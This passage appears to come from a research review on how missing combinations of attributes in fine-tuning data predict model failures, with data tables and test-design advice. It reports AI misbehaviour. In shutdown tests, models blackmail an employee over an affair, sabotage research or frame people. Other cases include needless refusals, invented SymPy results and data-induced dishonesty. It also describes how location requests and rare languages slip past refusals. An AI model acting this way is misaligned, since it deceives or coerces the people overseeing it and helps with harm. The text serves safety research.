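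### Faults without an empty cell

Other faults in Tülu 3 come from combinations that are common in the data but unbalanced.

SURF found that the model writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF linked this to coding data, with 831 hits out of 1,000 for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset and about 300 elsewhere.

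*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces such links to the curator's purpose, which determines both the task and the style of the examples. The two therefore occur together even though neither causes the other, and the data doesn't indicate which of the two the model should learn.

A more harmful case is NuminaMath, which makes up 6.8% of the Tülu 3 mix. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. About 65% of its answers use SymPy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run SymPy, but it has learned to write the code and sometimes invents the result.

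To test the link between LaTeX and SymPy use, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning. The model's use of SymPy, a tool it doesn't have, rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. Adding LaTeX questions with ordinary answers to the training data would probably weaken the link. But the data would still contain thousands of examples that use the missing tool, and balancing attributes wouldn't correct them.

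Layout can have a similar effect. In some of the training data, prompts with headings like "Context:" call for short answers about a passage, such as "YES". The team gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the same layout, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often leaving out its reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, changed little.

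Murray and colleagues also traced the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Jiang and colleagues had found by searching the data for correlations. It occurs in over 100,000 examples and in 93% of the answers to maths prompts with two numbered parts. Jiang and colleagues report that it came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. In a second set of training runs, models never used the phrase if the team removed it from all the examples, and used it less as the team added two-part problems without it. The phrase is harmless, but the experiment shows that the model had learned roughly how often to use it, rather than a fixed rule.

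### What later training changes

Like Olmo 3, Tülu 3 went through DPO and then reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues measured three learned habits after each stage, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but none disappeared. The team found no simple way to predict the changes. The habit of inventing SymPy results persisted through reinforcement learning on maths, where a wrong answer earns no reward.

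The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 were trained on the same instruction data, and all three clearly showed its correlations. The smallest model followed them most consistently.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They studied only single answers, not longer conversations, where habits may differ. They observed the faults in the finished model but traced them only to the supervised data, so they can't say what the preference pairs or rewards contributed. Their retraining experiments also left out the full reinforcement learning stage. A developer who fixed the invention questions would have good reason to expect an improvement after instruction tuning, but couldn't predict its size in the released model.

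### Models with closed training data

SURF needs only a model's answers, so the team also ran it on commercial models from late 2025. The table shows what share of 75 prompts from each search produced the fault.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
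| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These figures measure how well the search succeeded, not how often users encounter the faults. But the failures were repeatable. When the team reworded the best prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe how Claude should behave, greatly reduced the failures without eliminating them.

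The companies don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues can only infer that these faults have the same kind of cause. Some are hard to connect to any attribute that anyone would have included in a table of training data. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it valid that 2+5=7?". It also rejected most other small sums, except where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

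A developer with access to the training data can sometimes find the cause of unwanted behavior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*. This is evidence that one dataset can make a frontier model more dishonest, but not that a missing attribute combination was responsible.

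### What a count before training would have flagged

For four of the faults, the table estimates what the Allen Institute would have found if it had counted pairs of prompt and response attributes before training Tülu 3, with a minimum of 30 examples per pair. The LaTeX row assumes that SymPy is as common in answers to LaTeX prompts as in the rest of NuminaMath. The "elucidate" row counts uses of the word.

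| Fault | Examples that teach it | Examples that don't | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying true inventions | about 250 | few | yes |
| Code after "elucidate" | about 1,700 | up to 300 | probably not |
| SymPy after LaTeX | about 9,500 | about 5,100 | no |
| "I hope it is correct" | over 100,000 | at least 7,500 | no |

The count would probably have identified only the invention questions, and only if someone had chosen "asks when a person invented something" as an attribute. A measure of correlation could have identified the other three, as Jiang and colleagues' search did for the last of them.

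It would also have flagged very many harmless gaps, because most pairs of narrow attributes never occur together, as was true of InsTag's tags. With 25,000 clusters each for prompts and responses, the table would have 625 million pairs. If each example had ten prompt attributes and ten response attributes, the dataset could cover at most about 15% of them.

A better approach is to look for pairs that are much rarer than expected by chance. CoCoNot makes up about 1.2% of the data. If corrections are about that common overall, 250 invention questions should have about three corrections and 247 ordinary answers. Nearly all the answers are corrections, so this approach would reveal the shortage of ordinary answers.

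Sorting responses into a few broad kinds, such as ordinary answer, code, refusal, correction and story, would reduce the table to 125,000 cells. But many surprising gaps would still be deliberate, since requests for help with building a weapon should never get a helpful answer and recipes rarely need a correction. If a tenth of the cells needed checking, at a minute each, the work would take one person about five working weeks. Murray's Hugging Face page has the clusters and attributes for about 938,000 of the examples, so other researchers could run the count and see how many cells it flags.

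Someone would still have to decide which gaps matter, and *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* suggests a way to rank them. In one experiment, a language model learned to tell Spanish code from English prose, with no examples of English code or Spanish prose. On the missing combinations, it sorted texts by language instead of by whether they were code.

The experiments covered 663 pairs of attributes in Qwen3-1.7B, each trained with two of the four cells missing. A single strength score $s$ for each attribute was enough to predict most results:

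$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $d$ is how strongly the model follows attribute $A$ over attribute $B$ in the missing cells, measured in log-odds. Scores fitted to the other pairs predicted which attribute would win in 92.4% of cases. By this account, a gap is dangerous when an accidental attribute is stronger than the one the developer wants the model to learn.

Language was among the strongest attributes, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. This may help explain the results on the invention questions, where the model was meant to detect false claims but could rely on the form of the question instead. It is also a reason to start with the gaps where a language or writing style always appears with refusal. Naming the intended attribute in an instruction usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, so a developer who can't fill a gap may still be able to reduce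 the harm.

The scores come from classifiers choosing between two labels, not from models writing answers, and the pattern they show doesn't always hold. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood, but it learned to sort by confidence when the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and the write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

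## Refusals and values in settings the safety data left out

Most of the faults in Tülu 3 made its answers worse, but a gap in safety data can lead a model to help with something harmful. Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on typed English requests in ordinary chats. People also use models in other languages, ask them to find things in pictures, and have them operate software with little supervision. Researchers have compared models' behaviour in these settings with their behaviour in ordinary English chats, and some have changed the training data to test whether a missing combination explains the difference.

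### The same question, answered in words or with a location

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Many can answer with a location in the picture, given as a point or a box, which another program can use to click a button or steer a robot. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models each of 15,401 harmful questions about pictures twice, once requesting a written answer and once a location. One question asks which area of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing. A model that refused to answer in words marked part of the room with a box when asked for a location.

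The table shows the five models' average refusal rate. The bias questions ask which person in a picture fits a stereotype.

| Kind of harm | Questions | Refused, written answer | Refused, location | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% | 43.5 points |
| Social bias | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% | 59.2 points |
| Physical danger around robots | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% | 31.1 points |

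For every kind of harm, every model refused requests for a location less often than requests for an answer in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal rates in both forms, refused 93.6% of direct-harm requests for words and 74.1% of those for locations. VisionReasoner-7B had both the smallest difference, on physical danger (20.1% for words and 3.0% for locations), and the largest, on bias (86.1% and 0.6%). VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the bias questions that asked for a location, yet the model gave a location more than 99% of the time.

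A language model judged the answers and counted an empty answer or a box around something irrelevant as a refusal. A model that failed to find the target therefore looked safe, so the true difference may be larger.

The team told models to refuse dangerous requests and gave them dummy coordinates for doing so, but this did not solve the problem. With these instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 39.5% of location requests involving direct harm, up from 9.7%, but it also refused 43.7% of harmless written questions of the same kind, up from none.

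Shayegani and colleagues suspect that the training data contains few examples pairing a location request with a refusal, because safety examples teach models to refuse in text and location examples teach them to give coordinates. Outsiders cannot check this for Claude or Gemini, but the team could deliberately create the same gap in an open model's training data and observe the effect.

### Emptying one cell at a time

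The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a full mixture of data and on versions with parts removed. Sorting each mixture by form of request and desired response gives four cells. The model should answer "near-misses", which are harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Training mixture | Text, refuse | Text, comply | Location, refuse | Location, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,948 |
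| Safety data in text form only | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,548 |
| Safety data in location form only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,948 |
| No near-misses | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1,548 |
| No examples that give a location | 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

The next table shows how often each trained model refused. The harmful requests and the harmless location requests come from the direct-harm set. The harmless text requests come from MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless picture questions that look dangerous.

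| Training mixture | Harmful, text | Harmful, location | Harmless, text | Harmless, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 1.0% |
| Full | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Safety data in text form only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% | 1.0% |
| Safety data in location form only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% | 4.3% |
| No near-misses | 99.4% | 99.8% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| No examples that give a location | 88.9% | 100.0% | 30.3% | 100.0% |

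After training on text-only safety data, the model refused location requests 1.8% of the time for direct harm, 0% for bias and 3.0% for physical danger. All three rates are lower than the original model's, even though the same training made the model refuse direct harm requests in text more often.

The direction of the error was also predictable. Every location example in that mixture was answered with coordinates, and the model gave coordinates for nearly everything. When every location example was a refusal, the model refused every harmless location request. These refusals were partly due to lost ability, because the model's success rate on PointArena, a test of finding things in pictures, fell from 65.5% to 6.7%. But a version trained to refuse with dummy coordinates still succeeded on 52.5% of the test and refused 95.7% of the harmless location requests.

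Safety data in location form raised refusals in both forms, but safety data in text form lowered refusals in location form. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that the text-only mixture had only 20 refusals, against 100, but point out that 20 were enough to raise refusals in text.

Another difference between the two mixtures may explain more. The 1,548 location examples in the text-only mixture all comply, which could have taught the model never to refuse a location. The location-only mixture had no text examples, so nothing in it discouraged refusals from spreading to text. That may also be why over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55.0%, compared with 24.7% for the full mixture. A fairer test would train on text refusals without any location examples, which none of the published versions did. The text-only mixture also had no refusals of bias questions in either form, so its 0% on bias reflects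 two gaps.

Counting pairs of attributes before training would have revealed most of these problems. It would have missed one in the mixture without near-misses, because that mixture had 1,548 examples of complying with location requests. All of these were ordinary object-finding tasks, so none combined a location request and a sensitive subject with compliance. The model refused 68.0% of harmless location requests in the direct-harm set and all of those in the bias set.

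Missing topics did less damage than missing forms. Without any bias data, the model still refused 73.4% of harmful location requests about bias, compared with 92.8% for the full mixture. No mixture included physical danger around robots, yet training on the full mixture raised refusals of location requests on that topic from 4.9% to 68.9%. Treating every empty cell as equally serious would therefore have overstated the risk from missing topics. These comparisons all come from one model, so the balance might differ in others.

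### Refusals in less used languages

A model could in principle apply refusals learned in English to every other language it knows. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this on three open models in 23 languages, grouped by share of the Common Crawl web archive. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages most common in the archive, such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in seven less common ones, such as Korean and Hindi, and 43.9% in the six rarest, such as Swahili and Burmese. In the rarest group, they refused an average of only 9.8% of harmless requests.

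The models might have failed to recognize harm in the rarer languages, or recognized it without refusing. To find out, Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts in the common languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v$, and the harmfulness score of a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some languages where the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts in the rarer languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. Shayegani and colleagues saw something similar with location requests, which produced activations closer to those for harmless prompts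 than the same questions asked in words.

This suggests that some language gaps may take little effort to fill. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language to set a threshold for that language. They then strengthened or removed the harmfulness direction while the model answered, without retraining it. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. However, the model still answered some harmful prompts after the team added the direction.

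Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested more directly how English safety data affects other languages. They found connections between neurons that matter for refusals and fine-tuned only the parameters involved, less than 1% of the model. They trained one version on English examples alone and another on English examples and their translations. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over English and several less widely used languages.

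| Model and test | Before | English data only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

English data alone removed more than two thirds of Gemma's unsafe answers on both tests, but it did not help Qwen on MultiJail. Qwen's two starting figures may be swapped, because elsewhere in the paper it does worse on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x, but its MultiJail result after training, 23.39%, is no improvement on either figure. The effect of leaving out the same languages therefore depended on the model.

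Data in a range of languages also helped with languages it did not include. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one of five languages. On MultiJail, unsafe answers in the omitted language fell from 10.10% to 3.87% on average. A table of language by response would have had an empty cell for the omitted language each time. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that refusals carried over to 16 new languages in smaller models.

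Adding the missing combinations to the training data did not guarantee success, either. When Miao and colleagues updated all of Qwen's parameters, its rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages, fell only from 28.11% to 24.48%. Updating only the selected parameters reduced it to 8.29%.

The starting language matters too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that internal directions like the one Aziz and colleagues used worked broadly in other languages when they were taken from languages with good or partial safety training. Directions from languages where the model was strongly misaligned did not work reliably in any language. This is evidence about a model's internal workings, not its training data, but it suggests that a developer can expect more transfer from languages in which the model already refuses well.

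When a model understands a language poorly, that can hide a gap in its safety between languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They could state the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four less widely used languages. They gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in those languages, which could look like better safety. Among the requests the models understood, excluding those about copyright, the rates were 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages.

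The apparent size of a language gap depends on the measure. A confused reply is neither an unsafe answer nor a refusal, so it makes a language look safer in Miao and colleagues' count of unsafe answers and more dangerous in Aziz and colleagues' count of refusals.

### Safety training made of chats

A model that uses tools to carry out tasks faces choices that seldom arise in chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic report to which Hollander was responding, examines one resulting failure. In a fictional test, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company plans to shut it down and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

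At the time, the great majority of Claude's training in being helpful, honest and harmless used chats without tools. The team considered whether this training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills. They concluded that it came largely from gaps in the safety training. By their account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about hostile AIs.

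Some evidence fits this account well. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to a character with that name. Later reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, so it is less likely that training had been encouraging it. But this evidence is indirect, and the attempts to fix the problem are more informative.

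The table compares different additions to Sonnet 4's training. The last column is the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with safe actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
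| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Counting attribute combinations would have wrongly ranked the dataset behind the 15% figure above the advice dataset. The first dataset contained about 10,000 examples of nearly the same situation as the tests, all with the right action. By count, it thoroughly covered the combination of tools, temptation and safe action, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. The advice dataset had no examples of that combination, since it consisted of ordinary chats in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Training on it almost eliminated the misbehaviour.

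The responses in the better datasets explained why an action was right. In the weaker one, Claude tended to carry on with its task and ignore the unethical option. The team got better responses by giving Claude extra instructions as it wrote them, such as to be honest about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document describing the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. A developer could also label whether each response gives its reasons and count how many do.

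Training on examples close to the test also did little to improve Sonnet 4's results on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Filling a gap with close copies of the test can therefore make the test less useful for finding related failures.

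Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

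The experiment closest to filling in the missing attribute used reinforcement learning on chats where a user makes a harmful request. The team added tool definitions that were never useful for the request, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Misbehaviour on the tests then fell faster during training. The team calls this reduction substantial in the introduction, but small though significant in the results. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much the tools contributed.

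These results make a gap in the safety training a plausible cause, but they don't rule out others. Each remedy that worked also changed something other than the missing combination, and the examples that supplied that combination most directly helped least.

### Identical examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues show that fine-tuning data may not determine which value a model learns. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the team trained models on generated documents that discuss a spec.

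Their simplest experiment used chats about cheese, with preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. The team wrote a spec for each explanation, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport. The model trained on documents about American values gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. The documents had a stronger effect when followed by cheese chats than when followed only by general instruction data, so the cheese examples contributed to what the models learned.

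In the cheese data, price and origin always point to the same choice. A choice between a cheap foreign cheese and an expensive American one would separate them, and a developer who labelled both attributes could count such examples and find none. But that count would be the same for both models, so it could not predict that they would learn different values. A score for how strongly the original Llama responds to price and to origin could not predict this either.

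A gap can therefore show where the fine-tuning data doesn't determine a model's behaviour, but not what the model will do there. The behaviour was easier to predict in the location experiments, where all the remaining examples of one form had the same response. When two explanations fit the examples equally well, a developer also needs to know what the model learned earlier, or to test the model.

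Li and colleagues then tried the method on a test similar to the one with the company's email. Their spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn chats without tools. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Model | Before | Chats with written reasoning | Documents, then chats |
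|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Documents and chats together had a much larger effect than either alone. As with Anthropic's advice data, the improvement extended to a setting absent from the fine-tuning examples. But the documents discussed the same temptations that the tests present, so the improvement did not extend to an unrelated subject.

The team also varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer chats to reach similar performance when it was trained on the documents first. With the most chats and written reasoning, however, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Training on documents first may matter most when fine-tuning data is scarce.

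The tests of misbehaviour in *Model Spec Midtraining* are not fully comparable with the cheese experiment. They used models that had already gone through instruction tuning, as one of the paper's authors explained in a forum discussion. The cheese models were trained on their documents before they learned to act as assistants, which is the order the team intends.

The team also tested whether a spec should cover more cases or explain its rules. They expanded five rules into two versions of the same length, one with many detailed subrules and the other with reasons for each rule. Both reduced misbehaviour, but the two versions differed more in how often the model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify causing harm. For Qwen2.5, subrules cut this rate from 20% to 12%, while reasons, which can cover cases that nobody listed, cut it to 2%.

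### How far distant data reaches

Documents do not always have this effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training in areas such as maths and coding, without safety training.

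The documents shifted answers to multiple-choice questions about similar stories in the expected direction. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents. The three copies did not differ significantly on average across the tests with tools.

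These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the setups differ. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing well or badly in particular scenarios, rather than explaining a spec for the model itself. The training also included no later examples of the model acting on the values in the documents, and Li and colleagues also found documents much less effective without such examples.

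Later training can also erase a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents meant to instil a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) suggests that coding data preserves such values better than general helpfulness data. A table of combinations doesn't record the order of training examples, so two training runs with identical counts could produce models with different values.

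Work at Google DeepMind provides further evidence that distant examples can help. Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn chats giving difficult advice. They chose four tests that each differed from this data in a stated way, such as having several turns, tools or a user who keeps up the pressure. In one, the model acted as a therapist to a client with worsening delusions. Fine-tuning improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant.

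An earlier dataset from the same project had the opposite problem. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and wrote examples of it doing so. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the set lacked clear questions with direct answers. A table of question clarity by response would have shown the gap and the likely direction of the error. The researchers found that mixing in ordinary instruction data helped a lot with such problems, because it contains many requests that don't call for the trait they were teaching.

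## Testing whether gaps predict failures

No published study appears to have counted the attribute combinations in a real instruction or preference dataset and then checked whether the trained model fails more often on the missing ones. In the closest experiments, researchers either created the gap, as with location requests and refusals, or traced a known fault back to the data, as with Tülu 3. These experiments show that a gap can cause a failure, but not how many of the gaps in an ordinary dataset cause failures.

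*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, applies combinatorial methods to the questions used to test language models, rather than to training data. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) measured training data in *Rethinking Data Selection*, but by cluster rather than by combination. Using two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, they grouped examples with similar internal activations and compared each cluster's share of a selected subset with its share of the full dataset. Models trained on subsets whose shares differed more from the full dataset's tended to be less accurate, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

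Part of this correlation probably comes from subset size. The subsets ranged from 1% to 75% of the data, and a larger subset both resembles the whole more closely and gives the model more examples. Picking one example from each cluster worked about as well as random selection on the three question sets, but on the more varied Tülu 3 data it beat every other method the team tried for small subsets.

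Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, come nearest to the missing study. They took Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3, and used sparse autoencoder features to sort its preference prompts into groups and the features of its responses into others. For prompt group $k$ and response group $m$, they computed

$$\text{score}(k,m) = \bar{u}_m(\text{in group } k) - \bar{u}_m(\text{outside group } k)$$

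where $u_m$ measures how much more strongly the preferred response in an example shows the features in group $m$ than the rejected one does. The first term is its average over the examples whose prompts best fit group $k$, and the second is its average over the rest. A large positive value predicts that DPO will increase those features in responses to such prompts.

They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the data and compared its responses before and after DPO. Predictions based on response features across the whole dataset explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes, while predictions for prompt-specific pairs explained 58%. The team suggests that many prompt groups, often only about 0.1% of the data each, are too rare to change the model noticeably. Some specific predictions did come true, such as the model becoming more sycophantic about speculative physics.

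This is good evidence that pairs of prompt and response attributes can predict what a model learns. But the method scores pairs that have examples, and the test prompts came from Dolci, so the results don't show what happens when a pair has no examples.

### What a fair test needs

Testers should fix the attributes, their values and the minimum count before anyone looks at the model's failures. With enough attributes, someone who has seen the failures can nearly always find one that separates them from the successes. The rotated-digit result, for instance, depended on one attribute that a second network had learned. If testers adjust the minimum count to fit one dataset, they need to test it on another.

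Next, the testers need new prompts for both empty and filled cells. The people who write and grade them shouldn't know which cells are empty. With 50 prompts per pair, the 53 pairs from the cooking and chemistry example would take up to 2,650 prompts, and the testers could estimate a 20% failure rate for one pair to within about 11 percentage points. Each prompt in that example contains six pairs, so the testers should vary the attributes outside the pair they're testing. Otherwise, they could blame one pair for a failure caused by another. They can also follow *M³-Test*, which counts a failure only if the model succeeds on the original version of the request.

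Comparing failure rates before and after training shows whether training changed anything, but testers also need a control model trained on other data to tell whether the specific data caused the change. Wang and colleagues, whose text made a model favour Ronald Reagan, also trained a model on text meant to promote New York City. The share of answers naming the city fell, but it fell even further, to 0.8%, after fine-tuning on ordinary text, so the promotional text probably didn't cause the fall.

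In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning and collect 20 answers to each. They count a failure as new only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. The second condition matters because, with this many questions, an increase of half a percentage point can be significant.

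The strongest part of the test is retraining the model with some cells removed. The testers should pick these cells at random from those that have examples, so that difficult combinations are no more likely to be removed than easy ones. Removing Welsh refusals, for example, also reduces the amount of Welsh and the number of refusals in the data. To keep those totals the same, the testers can replace the removed examples with Welsh answers and English refusals.

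Testers also need repeated runs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the rates of harmful compliance in three runs differing only in random seed were typically within 5 points of each other, but were sometimes as much as 26 points apart. A typical spread of 5 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3. If testers compare three runs whose training data includes a cell with three whose data lacks it, a difference of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

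Retraining several times for every cell would take a lot of compute. A plan that takes less is to choose 12 pairs and leave out a random half of them in each of 24 runs. Each pair is then missing from about 12 runs and present in about 12, so every run provides evidence about all the pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose the testers use the same four attributes (topic, language, request form and desired response) and a new dataset in which 13 of the 53 pairs are empty. They train a model, test every pair and find that 12 pairs fail by the standard they set beforehand.

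| | Fails | Doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pairs | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Filled pairs | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 41 | 53 |

The count flagged 13 pairs, of which 8 fail, so its precision is 62%. Twelve pairs fail in total, so its recall is 67%. A developer who filled every gap would therefore write examples for five pairs that didn't need them and miss four that did.

The failure rate is 62% for empty pairs and 10% for filled ones, a ratio of about six. With so few pairs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17, assuming the pairs are independent. Because pairs share values and prompts, the real uncertainty is larger.

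Overall accuracy would be misleading. The gap count classifies 44 of the 53 pairs correctly (83%), but predicting no failures at all would be correct for 41 (77%). Chen and colleagues faced the same problem because only about 22% of their test cases showed a new failure, so they also scored forecasts on a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. On such a set, the expected score is 77% for the gap count and 50% for predicting no failures.

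### Why empty pairs might fail anyway

A pair may be rare because it is difficult. For example, people who struggle to write Welsh safety examples leave that cell empty, and a model pretrained on little Welsh does poorly on the same requests. The next table groups the invented results by how often the model failed on each pair before fine-tuning.

| | Empty pairs that fail | Filled pairs that fail |
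|---|---|---|
| Hard before training | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Easy before training | 0 of 3 | 0 of 35 |
| All | 8 of 13 | 4 of 40 |

80% of the hard pairs and none of the easy pairs fail, whether or not the data has examples of them. The totals are the same as before, but difficulty now explains the whole difference, and there is no sign that filling the gaps would help.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) gives an example of one attribute accounting for failures in a combination. It compared languages that are common in training data with languages such as Khmer and Lao. Qwen 2.5 7B was more sycophantic in the second group by 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety topics. The interaction between language and topic is only 1.6 points, so nearly all of the difference is also present on harmless topics. A tester who looked only at dangerous requests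 in Khmer would miss this and might blame a lack of Khmer safety data.

Pretraining can hide the effect of a gap as well as exaggerate it. A model may handle an empty pair because its pretraining data included similar text, which could explain some of the five empty pairs on which the model doesn't fail. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on combinations of objects that never appeared together in its pretraining data. CLIP's success on these combinations depended on how often the individual objects had appeared in that data.

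Testers can partly separate the two influences. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information to distinguish pairs that are rare because their concepts are rare from pairs whose concepts appear together less often than their individual frequencies would predict. Testers can do the same calculation for Olmo 3 because its pretraining data is public. When a model's pretraining data is not public, the best available substitute is its failure rate before fine-tuning.

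A regression can then estimate what an empty cell adds:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 e_c + \beta_2 b_c + \beta_3 f_c$$

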